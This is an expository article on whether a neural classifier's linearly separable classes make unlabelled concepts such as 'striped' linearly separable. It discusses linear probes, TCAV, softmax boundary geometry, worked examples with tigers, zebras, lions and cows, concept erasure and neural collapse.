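# Whether linearly separable classes imply linearly separable concepts in neural networks

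## Classes, concepts and linear probes

A neural network classifier turns each input into a long vector of numbers and divides the space of these vectors with flat boundaries. If the network classifies well, these boundaries separate its classes, which means the classes are linearly separable. Researchers often care about other properties, or concepts, that nobody labelled during training, such as whether the animal in a photograph has stripes. Their most common tools, such as linear probes, look for a flat boundary for these concepts too. Linearly separable classes don't logically guarantee that such a boundary exists, but many concepts can be separated this way in trained networks, and much of the research concerns which concepts those are and why.

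### The last layer of a classifier

A typical classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which holds nearly all the layers, maps an input $x$ to a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. This vector is the input's representation at the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the output. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it has 2,048 numbers. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a single number $b_k$, the bias, for each class $k$, and from these it computes a score for the class, the logit:

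$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for zebra, lion and cow into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit is always the prediction.

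Training adjusts the weights of both the feature extractor and the final layer to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. The final layer can only compute weighted sums, so the feature extractor has to produce representations for which weighted sums are enough to tell the classes apart. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes the loss as putting direct pressure on the last layer to become linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers as a by-product.

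Two sets of vectors, $A$ and $B$, are linearly separable if there is a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b > 0$ for every $h$ in $A$ and $w \cdot h + b < 0$ for every $h$ in $B$. The points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$ form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. For example, red and blue dots on a sheet of paper are linearly separable if a straight line can be drawn with all the red dots on one side and all the blue dots on the other. If the blue dots form a ring around the red dots, no straight line separates them, although a circle would. The dots are linearly separable exactly when a rubber band stretched around the red dots and another stretched around the blue dots enclose areas that do not meet.

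With three or more classes, "linearly separable" can mean two things. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes separating every pair of groups from separating each group from all the others together, which is a stricter condition. If three clumps lie in a row, a straight line can separate any two of them, but no single line can separate the middle clump from both its neighbours. A softmax layer can still classify all three without error. For example, if $h$ is a single number, logits of $-h$, $1$ and $h$ make the middle class win whenever $h$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. A perfect softmax classifier therefore guarantees only that each pair of its classes is linearly separable.

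### The stripes question

Suppose engineers train a network on photographs of animals, labelled only with the animal's name. Someone then labels a set of pictures as striped or not striped and asks whether a hyperplane in the penultimate layer separates the two groups. These new labels are concept labels, and the network was not trained on them. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) posed this question in *Concept Activation Regions*, with tigers, lions, cows and zebras as the classes, and argued that a network that separates its classes need not separate the striped animals from the rest.

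Whether separable classes make a concept separable depends a lot on how the concept relates to the classes. A concept is class-determined if every member of a class shares it or every member lacks it, so its positive examples are a union of whole classes. "Striped" is class-determined in Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 yes-or-no attributes, which *Learning Multiple Visual Tasks while Discovering their Structure* (2015) uses as a test set. The annotators labelled kinds of animal rather than single photographs, which saves a great deal of labour (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, *Zero-Shot Learning*, 2017). Every zebra photograph therefore counts as striped, even a close-up of a hoof. Since the kind of animal determines the label, a network that names animals correctly already has the information needed to tell which ones count as striped. But its classes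 may not be arranged so that one hyperplane can separate the striped ones from the rest.

"Facing left" is a within-class concept because some zebras face left and others do not. They all carry the label "zebra", and the loss contains no term that depends on which way they face. The network may preserve this difference up to the penultimate layer, or may lose it as the zebra representations draw together. We can infer very little about which has happened from the classes being separable.

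Whether a concept is within-class or class-determined depends on the classes and on how the concept is labelled. For a network with a class "cat", "striped" is a within-class concept, since tabbies have stripes and black cats do not. In CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, one annotator labelled the attributes of each photograph. To reduce the noise, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) replaced these labels with a majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were. The vote turned within-class concepts into class-determined ones.

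*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species-level labels produced by the vote agree with the per-photograph labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when the annotator was certain. Some of the disagreement comes from annotator error, but some comes from real variation between sexes and plumages, or from body parts that the photograph does not show. Under species-level labels, a model can score 100% on every concept by recognising the species and looking up its attributes. The team also trained models that had to score each concept from a small patch of the image, and found that these models used the bird's head to score concepts about its body, wings and tail. A good score on a class-determined concept may therefore show only that the model recognises the class.

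### Linear probes

Researchers usually look for a concept in a network by training a linear probe. They freeze the network so that training the probe doesn't change it, record its representations of a set of inputs, and train a separate linear classifier to predict a label from those representations.

Alain and Bengio introduced probes as a general tool and first used them to predict the network's own classes. They fitted a probe of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ after each of the 16 blocks of layers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On validation images, a probe on the raw input had an error rate of 99%. The error rate fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last.

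A layer cannot add information about the input. It can only pass on or discard what it receives from the layer before it, but later layers often present that information in a form that is easier to read linearly. A photograph's pixels contain its class, but no weighted sum of them will recover it, whereas a weighted sum of late-layer activations often will. A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can read a piece of information, so a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. High probe accuracy is also not always a result of training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

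They also remarked that a probe can predict labels other than the network's own classes, which extends probing from classes to concepts.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built an explanation method on this step in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To study "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things as positives and, usually, random pictures as negatives. Thirty positives from an image search were enough in one of their tests. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the representations at some layer, and fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C$, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary hyperplane, pointing towards the positives.

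The analyst then uses the CAV as a direction in which to nudge representations. For a photograph with representation $h$, the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ is the rate at which its logit changes for a tiny step along $v_C$:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{z_k(h + \epsilon v_C) - z_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla z_k(h) \cdot v_C$$

The gradient $\nabla z_k(h)$ gives the rate at which the logit changes with each number in $h$. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of class-$k$ inputs for which this sensitivity is positive. A score near 1 for zebras and stripes means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for nearly every zebra photograph. Any random set of pictures also yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against new random negatives. They keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores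 differ from 0.5.

At the penultimate layer, the logit for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h + b_k$. Its gradient is $w_k$, so the sensitivity is $w_k \cdot v_C$ for every photograph. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that a single CAV's score at this layer is therefore either 0 or 1. The score is 1 if the concept vector and the class's weight vector form an acute angle, and 0 otherwise. When the angle is close to 90°, a small change in the CAV can flip the score. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a concept with no real influence on the class, more examples make the CAV more stable, but the sensitivity remains equally likely to be positive or negative.

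The procedure assumes that the normal to the fitted boundary points from examples without the concept towards examples with it, but fitting software returns a vector for any data. If one set forms a clump and the other a ring around it, the software still returns a line, but moving at right angles to that line does not lead from "without" to "with". Crabbé and van der Schaar treat linear separability as an assumption that CAVs require, and propose concept activation regions, which may be curved or in several pieces, for concepts that violate it. In practice, analysts accept approximate separation. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifiers behind CAVs typically reach 80–95% accuracy. At the top of that range, the CAV summarises the difference between the two sets fairly well; at lower accuracies, more examples lie on the wrong side of the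 boundary.

### Three meanings of "linearly readable"

Researchers use phrases like "linearly readable" for at least three claims, and evidence for one may not settle whether the others are true. Later sections identify the claim tested in each study.

The most literal claim is that a hyperplane splits the given sample perfectly. This is easy to achieve in a high-dimensional space. To separate 100 examples in a layer of 2,048 numbers, a probe's 2,048 weights and bias must satisfy 100 conditions. With so many more unknowns than conditions, a solution almost always exists, even if the labels come from coin tosses. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted a probe for each of 148 everyday concepts, such as dog, car and building, using activations from a late part of ResNet-50 for 50 positive and 50 negative examples. All 148 probes classified every training example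 correctly.

The same probes averaged 81% accuracy on new pictures, where guessing gives 50%. This is evidence about a different claim, that a hyperplane predicts the concept well on examples outside the sample. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make this claim precise in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. For a given network, layer, concept and distribution of inputs, the claim is that some linear function has an expected error below a stated tolerance. Whether this is true may depend on any of these choices. The survey cites a network that models the board game Othello, in which linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%.

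A third claim is that the concept is one direction in the representation space and that the network uses this direction. Both parts need evidence beyond a probe's accuracy. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) addresses the first part by examining how representations in 46 image networks shift between pictures of two items and pictures of three. Within one kind of picture, such as dots or raised fingers, the shift had a consistent direction in every network. That direction carried over detectably to another kind of picture in only 47% of cases.

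*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can hold information that later computation never uses, such as a residue of earlier processing. To test whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to change the representation and observe the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such tests on image networks that count objects. Probes could recover the count accurately from the final layer's object vectors, but replacing those vectors did not affect the answer. Replacing the object vectors in the middle layers flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

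A TCAV score is an imperfect test of whether a network uses a concept. It is based on how the output responds to a change in the representation, but it can depend on the units of the representation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a probe's weight vector, which is a rule for reading representations, from a nudge, which is a displacement within them. The two behave differently when the units change. For example, suppose a penultimate layer has two numbers, the class weight vector is $(1, 1)$ and the CAV is $(1, -0.5)$. Their dot product is 0.5, so the TCAV score is 1. If we double the first number in every representation and halve the first class weight to compensate, the class vector becomes $(0.5, 1)$ and the normal of the same concept hyperplane becomes $(0.5, -0.5)$. The logits stay the same and the hyperplane divides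 the same examples, but the dot product is now $-0.25$ and the score is 0.

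## What softmax decision boundaries settle and leave open

The formula for the logits fixes the shape of a softmax classifier's decision boundaries, which determines which groups of examples a perfect classifier must separate linearly. It must separate every pair of classes, but it need not separate one class from all the others together, or the striped animals from the plain ones. Examples with three or four classes show this.

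### The boundary between two classes

Two classes $i$ and $j$ meet where the network gives them equal probability. Softmax divides both by the same sum, so the ratio of their probabilities depends only on their own two logits:

$$\frac{p(i \mid x)}{p(j \mid x)} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_j}} = e^{z_i - z_j}$$

The ratio is 1 when $z_i = z_j$. If we write out both logits and collect the terms, this condition becomes

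$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot h + (b_i - b_j) = 0$$

This is the equation of a hyperplane, with $w_i - w_j$ as its weight vector and $b_i - b_j$ as its bias. Class $i$ has the higher logit on the side that $w_i - w_j$ points towards. If the two weight vectors are identical, there is no boundary, and the class with the larger bias always has the higher logit. No other class appears in the equation, so adding more animals to the network does not by itself move the boundary between lions and tigers.

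If the network classifies every lion and every tiger correctly, all the lions lie on one side of this hyperplane and all the tigers on the other. A perfect classifier with $K$ classes therefore separates each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of classes in this way. That makes 6 pairs for four animals and 19,900 for the 200 bird species in CUB.

For a class-determined concept to be linearly separable, one hyperplane must separate all the classes that have the concept from all those that lack it. There are $2^{K-1} - 1$ ways to divide $K$ classes into two groups. Two classes can be divided in only one way, and the classifier guarantees that separation. Four animals can be divided in 7 ways, and the CUB classes in about $8 \times 10^{59}$. With three or more classes, the pairwise guarantees don't directly cover any of these divisions.

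### Class regions and their unions

The network predicts class $k$ when its logit is higher than each of the other $K-1$ logits. Each comparison confines $h$ to one side of a hyperplane, which is a half-space, so the region of class $k$ is an intersection of half-spaces:

$$R_k = \{h : (w_k - w_j) \cdot h + (b_k - b_j) > 0 \text{ for every } j \neq k\}$$

An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, which means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, give a short proof. Take two points $h_A$ and $h_B$ in the region and any point between them, $\lambda h_A + (1-\lambda) h_B$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Every logit at the new point is the same weighted average of its values at the two ends:

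$$z_j = \lambda z_j(h_A) + (1-\lambda) z_j(h_B)$$

Class $k$ has the highest logit at both endpoints, so its average logit is also the highest, and the point between them belongs to class $k$ too.

The proof doesn't use the true labels, so it holds for bad classifiers as well as good ones. Tětková and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of data2vec, an image network they kept frozen, and classified 47% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Training the whole network on the labels raised this to 84%. The regions of the predicted classes are convex at the last layer in both cases. We can draw conclusions about real lions and tigers only if the predictions are also right.

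The proof also covers only the layer that feeds the softmax. In an earlier layer, the boundaries may be curved, because there are nonlinear layers between it and the softmax. Tětková and colleagues measured this by choosing pairs of examples with the same predicted class, marking ten evenly spaced points on the line between their representations, and running each point through the rest of the network. In a network trained on data from wrist-worn motion sensors, about 80% of the points kept the pair's predicted class at the first layer measured, and 100% did at the last.

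A class-determined concept corresponds to a union of class regions. "Striped", for example, covers the tiger and zebra regions. Each region is convex, but their union may not be, because a straight line from one to the other may cross a third region. One side of a hyperplane is always convex, so if the union is not convex, no hyperplane can separate the tiger and zebra regions from all the others.

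A hyperplane may still separate the examples, because they may fill only part of their regions. Suppose a network has two numbers at its penultimate layer and three classes, whose weight vectors have equal length and point 120° apart. The classes' regions are then three wedges that meet at the origin. Any two wedges together span 240°, so their union is not convex. If all the examples of each class sit at one point in the middle of its wedge, the three points form a triangle, and a line can separate any one of them from the other two. Beygelzimer, Pál and colleagues (2019) draw the same wedges in *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification*, but with examples spread across them, and no line separates one class from the other two. Both cases have the same boundaries, so the boundaries alone don't determine whether the concept is linearly separable.

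The rubber-band test settles whether a hyperplane can separate the striped examples from the plain ones. *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (2017) notes that the test works in any number of dimensions if the rubber band is replaced by the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the points. No hyperplane can separate the groups if their averages are the same point, because $w \cdot h + b$ would have to be positive there if it were positive for every striped example, and negative there if it were negative for every plain one.

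### Tigers, zebras, lions and cows

Crabbé and van der Schaar start from the hyperplanes that any successful classifier must have between each pair of the four animals, and see no reason to expect another for stripes. They illustrate this with a drawing in which a line separates any two animals but none separates the striped pair (tiger and zebra) from the plain pair (lion and cow). They credit this criticism of CAVs to two papers from 2020.

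To put numbers on the drawing, suppose the penultimate layer has two units and places each animal at one corner of a square: tiger at $(1, 1)$, zebra at $(-1, -1)$, lion at $(1, -1)$ and cow at $(-1, 1)$. Each class's weight vector equals its point, and all biases are zero. The logits are then as follows.

| Photograph | Representation | Tiger logit | Zebra logit | Lion logit | Cow logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
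| Tiger | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The network classifies all four correctly, with a probability of about 0.78 for the right animal. Multiplying the weight vectors by five raises the probability to 0.9999 but doesn't move the boundaries. The boundary between tigers and lions is the horizontal axis, the boundary between tigers and cows is the vertical axis, and each animal's region is one quadrant. Since the weight vectors have equal length, each region is also the set of points closest to that animal's corner. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), the later journal version, proves in its supplement that regions defined by the nearest of several fixed points are always convex.

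The midpoint between the tiger and the zebra is $(0, 0)$, and so is the midpoint between the lion and the cow, so no line separates striped from plain. A line can classify at most three of the four animals correctly, for example by separating the tiger from the other three and labelling those plain. With equal numbers of each animal, that gives 75% accuracy.

The representation still contains enough information to identify stripes. An animal is striped exactly when its two numbers have the same sign, so the product $h_1 h_2$ is positive for striped animals and negative for plain ones. A linear probe cannot compute this product because it can only take a weighted sum of the two numbers. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that a concept arranged like this is well encoded even though it is not linearly separable, because its examples form clusters that do not mix with examples lacking the concept.

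If the zebra and the lion swap positions, along with their weight vectors, the zebra is at $(1, -1)$ and the lion at $(-1, -1)$. Each photograph still has a logit of 2 for the right animal and of $-2$, 0 and 0 for the others, so the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss are unchanged. But both striped animals now have $h_1 = 1$ and both plain ones have $h_1 = -1$, so the vertical axis separates them. Class separation therefore neither guarantees that stripes are linearly separable nor rules it out, and in this example the loss does not favor either arrangement.

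The swap also puts the two cats (tiger and lion) at opposite corners, so no line separates them from the hoofed animals (zebra and cow), as the vertical axis did before. Some such failure is unavoidable when four points lie in a plane. Radon's theorem states that we can always divide $d + 2$ points in $d$ dimensions into two groups whose convex hulls meet. So if a network has at least two more classes than it has numbers in its penultimate layer, some class-determined concept is not linearly separable, however well the network classifies.

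All of this shows only what is possible. Crabbé and van der Schaar's drawing does not show that trained networks put tigers and zebras at opposite corners. They used probing experiments, described in a later section, to find out how often a linear probe fails on a concept.

### One class against the rest

The simplest class-determined concept is membership of a single class, such as "is a zebra". There may be no hyperplane that separates zebras from all other animals, even though the network was trained on this label and computes a logit for it.

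A softmax layer can classify every example correctly even when no linear probe can separate one class from the rest. In the earlier example of three clumps in a row, suppose the logits for lion, zebra and cow are $-h$, 1 and $h$, with the lions at $h = -2$, the zebras at 0 and the cows at 2. All three predictions are correct, but the zebras lie between the lions and the cows, so no threshold on $h$ isolates them. With equal numbers of each animal, the most accurate linear probe for "zebra" is right two times in three, no better than answering "not a zebra" every time.

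The zebra logit is 1 for every photograph, so it can't by itself show whether the animal is a zebra. The model predicts zebra in the middle only because the other two logits are both below 1 there. Comparisons with different classes can set the boundary of a class's region in different places, and a single hyperplane cannot reproduce several comparisons at once.

Beygelzimer and colleagues give names to the two conditions. Examples are weakly linearly separable if there are weight vectors for which the correct class always has the highest score by some margin $\gamma$:

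$$w_y \cdot h \geq w_j \cdot h + \gamma \quad \text{for every } j \neq y$$

Here $y$ is the correct class. Examples are strongly linearly separable if each class's score is at least $\gamma/2$ for its own examples and at most $-\gamma/2$ for all others, so one hyperplane per class separates it from the rest. Strong separability implies weak separability. The reverse is true for two classes, because half the difference between their weight vectors, $(w_1 - w_2)/2$, separates them, but it is not true for three or more, as the wedges show.

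Weak separability is the standard meaning of "linearly separable" for several classes, and it is all that a perfect softmax classifier needs. The difference between weak and strong separability matters for algorithms that learn a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. For weakly separable examples, Beygelzimer and colleagues first had to map the data nonlinearly into a higher-dimensional space, where the examples become strongly separable.

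### Why extra dimensions are not enough

Radon's theorem applies only when the classes outnumber the dimensions, and many image classifiers have more dimensions than classes. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 dimensions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. More dimensions let the class points spread out more, but the softmax formula doesn't require them to.

Suppose a network has four numbers at its penultimate layer, one for each animal, and that these numbers are themselves the logits.

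| Photograph | Tiger logit | Zebra logit | Lion logit | Cow logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Zebra | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Lion | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Cow | 5 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

The highest number in each row belongs to the right animal, so every prediction is correct. The tiger and zebra rows add up to $(10, 10, 9, 9)$, and so do the lion and cow rows. The two pairs therefore share a midpoint again, so no hyperplane in the four-dimensional space separates them. The four points are the corners of a parallelogram, so they all lie in a two-dimensional plane. Adding another 2,044 zeros to each row would still leave stripes linearly inseparable.

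This example is more sensitive to small changes than the square. In two dimensions, we can move each animal a little in any direction and stripes will still not be linearly separable. In four dimensions, almost any small movement lifts one corner out of the plane. If we add a fifth number to the representation, 0.1 for the tiger and 0 for the others, a hyperplane can separate the striped animals from the rest. But the midpoints of the two pairs are only 0.05 apart, so the hyperplane has to pass through a narrow gap. Real classes contain many photographs. If the fifth number varies from 0 to 0.2 among tiger photographs, the hull of the striped group again includes the old midpoint, and no hyperplane can separate the two groups.

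Whether extra dimensions help therefore depends on how far the class points spread out and how tightly each class clusters around its point. Training may produce a better arrangement than the parallelogram. Under neural collapse, discussed in the next section, each class shrinks towards one point, and four such points form a tetrahedron.

Extra dimensions can also hold information that does not affect the class probabilities. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and therefore only on the components of $h$ along the directions $w_i - w_j$. With 1,000 classes, these directions span at most 999 dimensions. In ResNet-50, $h$ can therefore vary along at least 1,049 dimensions without changing any probability.

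This freedom matters most for within-class concepts such as "facing left". We can add a third number to the earlier square of animals and give it zero weight in every logit. If the number is 1 for animals that face left and $-1$ for those that face right, a linear probe can read which way each animal faces perfectly. If it is always 0, that information is lost. If it is 0 for animals that face left and either 1 or $-1$ for those that face right, the information is present, but no hyperplane separates the two groups. The predictions and the loss are identical in all three cases.

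Trained networks seem to keep some structure inside class regions. Tětková and colleagues linked each example to its ten nearest neighbours and traced the shortest path along these links between examples of the same predicted class. At the last layer, straight lines between such examples never leave the class, but the paths through neighbours sometimes left it, and some pairs had no path between them. The team suggests that some classes in the motion-sensor data consist of several disconnected clumps. The result does not show whether these clumps correspond to any concept a person would name.

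### Recovering a concept from the predicted class

In the square of animals, a linear probe cannot separate striped from plain, but anyone who sees the network's prediction can, because the animal is striped if the prediction is "tiger" or "zebra". *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies the same effect in the opposite setting, where engineers want a concept to be unreadable.

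In linear concept erasure, an engineer alters a network's representations so that no linear classifier can predict a concept such as a person's gender from them. The engineer then trains a linear classifier on the altered representations to predict something else, such as the person's profession. Earlier work had assumed that this classifier's predictions could not reveal gender, because the classifier is linear and no linear classifier can predict gender from the altered representations.

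To test the assumption, Ravfogel and colleagues measure how much a given family of classifiers can learn about a concept $c$ from a representation $h$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to c) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(c) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid h)$$

The first term is the lowest cross-entropy that classifiers in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without using $h$, and the second is the lowest they can reach with it. Representations are guarded against the concept if the difference is smaller than a chosen $\varepsilon$. For an evenly balanced yes-or-no concept, knowing the answer reduces cross-entropy by 1 bit.

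With equal numbers of each animal, the square is perfectly guarded against stripes when $\mathcal{V}$ contains the usual linear classifiers that output probabilities. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the two groups have the same average representation. If the two averages are equal, a linear score has the same average in both groups, and replacing every score by that average cannot raise a convex loss. Cross-entropy is convex, so the best linear probe on the square gives every animal a 50% chance of having stripes. This is compatible with the line that classifies 75% of the animals correctly, because any probabilities a linear probe attaches to that line are so badly wrong about the zebras that the loss is no better than for a constant guess.

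Ravfogel and colleagues use the same square as their example, with one cluster in each quadrant and the concept present in two opposite quadrants. They give the four classes weight vectors proportional to $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so that the predicted class identifies the quadrant. A second linear classifier can then determine the concept from the predicted class. For the animals, it would give tiger and zebra a weight of 1 and lion and cow a weight of $-1$.

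The two classifiers are both linear, but the step between them, choosing the highest logit, is not. The logits are weighted sums of $h$, so a linear probe on the logits can do no better than one on $h$. Choosing the highest logit discards most of the information in the logits and puts the rest into a form that a linear classifier can use.

#### The theorem for two classes

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the concept cannot leak in this way when there are only two predicted classes and classifiers can output only two probabilities, a fixed number $\delta$ on one side of a hyperplane and $1 - \delta$ on the other. If representations are guarded to within $\varepsilon$ against this family of classifiers, then so are the predictions of any two-class linear classifier trained on them. This is because a two-class prediction depends only on which side of one hyperplane the representation lies.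 A second classifier can keep that prediction, reverse it or ignore it, so the combination is still a classifier with one hyperplane, and the representations are guarded against all of those.

The square shows that the restriction is necessary. Suppose a two-class network separates tigers from all other animals, with the line $h_1 + h_2 = 1$ as its boundary. If it predicts "tiger", the animal is certainly striped, and if it predicts "not a tiger", the chance of stripes is one in three. The prediction therefore gives about 0.31 bits of information about stripes, although the usual linear probes can extract none from the representation. The theorem still holds because the square is not guarded against the restricted family, which includes a classifier that uses this same line to predict stripes with 75% accuracy.

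Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version for accuracy that does not need fixed probabilities. Suppose half of all examples have the concept, and no linear classifier beats 50% accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$. Then any two-class linear classifier predicts each class at nearly the same rate for examples with the concept as for examples without it. The differences in these rates add up to at most $4\varepsilon$ across the two classes. A concept that is unreadable in this stricter sense is therefore nearly independent of any two-class prediction.

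#### The theorem for several classes

The result reverses for more than two classes. Suppose hyperplanes divide the space into regions, and all the examples in each region share the same concept value. Then, even if the representations are guarded against every linear classifier, a softmax classifier with one class per region can reveal the concept almost completely, with predictions that carry more than $1 - \eta$ bits about it for any $\eta$ above zero.

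The proof builds this classifier from the hyperplanes. The weight vector for a region is the sum of the hyperplanes' normals, each with a plus sign if the region is on that hyperplane's positive side and a minus sign if it is on the negative side. For a point in region $j$, hyperplanes that have both $j$ and another region $m$ on the same side contribute equally to the logits for $j$ and $m$. Each hyperplane that separates the two regions increases the logit for $j$ relative to the logit for $m$, so $j$ has the largest logit. Multiplying all the weight vectors by a large number pushes the probability of $j$ towards 1. For the square, the hyperplanes are the two axes, with normals $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the resulting weight vectors are the four corners.

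The condition that each region has only one concept value is hard to satisfy for an arbitrary concept. It holds automatically for a class-determined concept and a perfect classifier, because each region contains one class and all members of a class have the same concept value. The network's final layer then serves as the classifier in the proof. The condition fails for a within-class concept such as "facing left", since you can't tell from the prediction "zebra" which way the animal faces.

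#### Experiments with biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both results on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labeled by gender and profession. They represented each biography by a vector from the last layer of BERT, a language model, and applied an erasure method that removes directions until linear classifiers can no longer predict gender. On the altered vectors, linear classifiers were at most 2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender.

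Ravfogel and colleagues then chose 15 random pairs of professions and trained a two-class classifier for each. The predicted professions revealed much less about gender than the original vectors did. They also trained two-class classifiers solely to leak gender. These leaked more than the profession classifiers did, but less than the original vectors contained. They attribute the remaining leak to the erasure not carrying over perfectly to new biographies.

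The test with more classes used classifiers with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 labels, again trained to reveal gender. With 4 to 8 labels, the predictions recovered almost all the information about gender from vectors in which linear classifiers could find almost none. The training procedure could invent whatever labels best revealed gender, rather than using professions. The experiment therefore confirms that a revealing set of labels exists, but does not show that an ordinary profession classifier would reveal as much.

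Erasure also differs from ordinary training because the engineers deliberately removed the directions that a linear probe would use. Training an image classifier involves no comparable pressure to hide stripes. Still, the experiment shows that the geometry of the square occurs outside toy examples. In vectors from a real language model, a single hyperplane can fail to separate a concept that is easy to recover from a few softmax regions. Later work on erasure takes this into account; *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), for example, fits a separate probe within each class. In all four image models that He and colleagues tested, erased attributes of face photographs remained linearly readable within classes.

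## When tightly grouped classes make concepts separable

In the square and the parallelogram of animals, no hyperplane separates the striped animals from the others because the midpoint between the tiger and zebra is also the midpoint between the lion and cow. This cannot happen if the class means, the average representations of the classes, are spread over enough dimensions. For any class-determined concept, some hyperplane then separates the means of the classes that have the concept from the means of the rest. It also separates the examples if they lie close enough to their class means. How close they must be depends heavily on how many classes share the concept.

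### Solving for the hyperplane

Call the class means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$. To separate striped from plain, we can look for a weight vector and a bias that give the tiger and zebra means a score of 1 and the lion and cow means a score of $-1$. For any concept, with $t_k$ as the target score of class $k$, this means solving

$$w \cdot \mu_k + b = t_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

These are $K$ linear equations with $d + 1$ unknowns, the $d$ numbers in $w$ and the bias. They have a solution for every choice of targets exactly when the class means are affinely independent, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. Three points are affinely independent if they aren't on one line, and four if they aren't in one plane. In general, $K$ points need at least $K - 1$ dimensions to be affinely independent.

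The square has four classes in two dimensions, which gives four equations but only three unknowns, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. The tiger at $(1, 1)$ and the zebra at $(-1, -1)$ require $w_1 + w_2 + b = 1$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b = 1$, which together give $b = 1$. The lion and the cow require $b = -1$, so the equations have no solution. The parallelogram had four dimensions, more than enough for four classes, but its corners all lay in one plane.

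Suppose we give each animal on the square a third coordinate, 1 for the tiger and zebra and $-1$ for the lion and cow. The tiger is then at $(1, 1, 1)$, the zebra at $(-1, -1, 1)$, the lion at $(1, -1, -1)$ and the cow at $(-1, 1, -1)$, which are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The sign of the third coordinate separates striped from plain, the sign of the first separates cats from hoofed animals, and the sign of the second separates the tiger and cow from the other two. The remaining four of the seven possible divisions each separate one animal from the rest, which a plane can do by cutting off that animal's corner.

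If a network has at least $K - 1$ dimensions, class means at random positions are almost certain to be affinely independent. ResNet-50 has more than enough dimensions for the ImageNet classes, so only a special arrangement of the means would violate the condition. But affine independence doesn't determine how wide the gap between the two groups is. The small fifth number added to the parallelogram, for example, made the four means affinely independent but left only a narrow gap. Whether the argument is useful in practice depends on where training puts the class means and how tightly the examples cluster around them.

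### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that image classifiers approach a very regular arrangement if training continues after they have stopped making errors on the training images. The loss is still above zero at that point, so the weights keep changing. The arrangement, which they named neural collapse, has four parts:

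- NC1: the representations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- NC2: the class means, measured from their common average, become equally long and form equal angles with each other, and these angles are as wide as possible.
- NC3: the final layer's weight vectors become proportional to these centred class means.
- NC4: the network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the representation.

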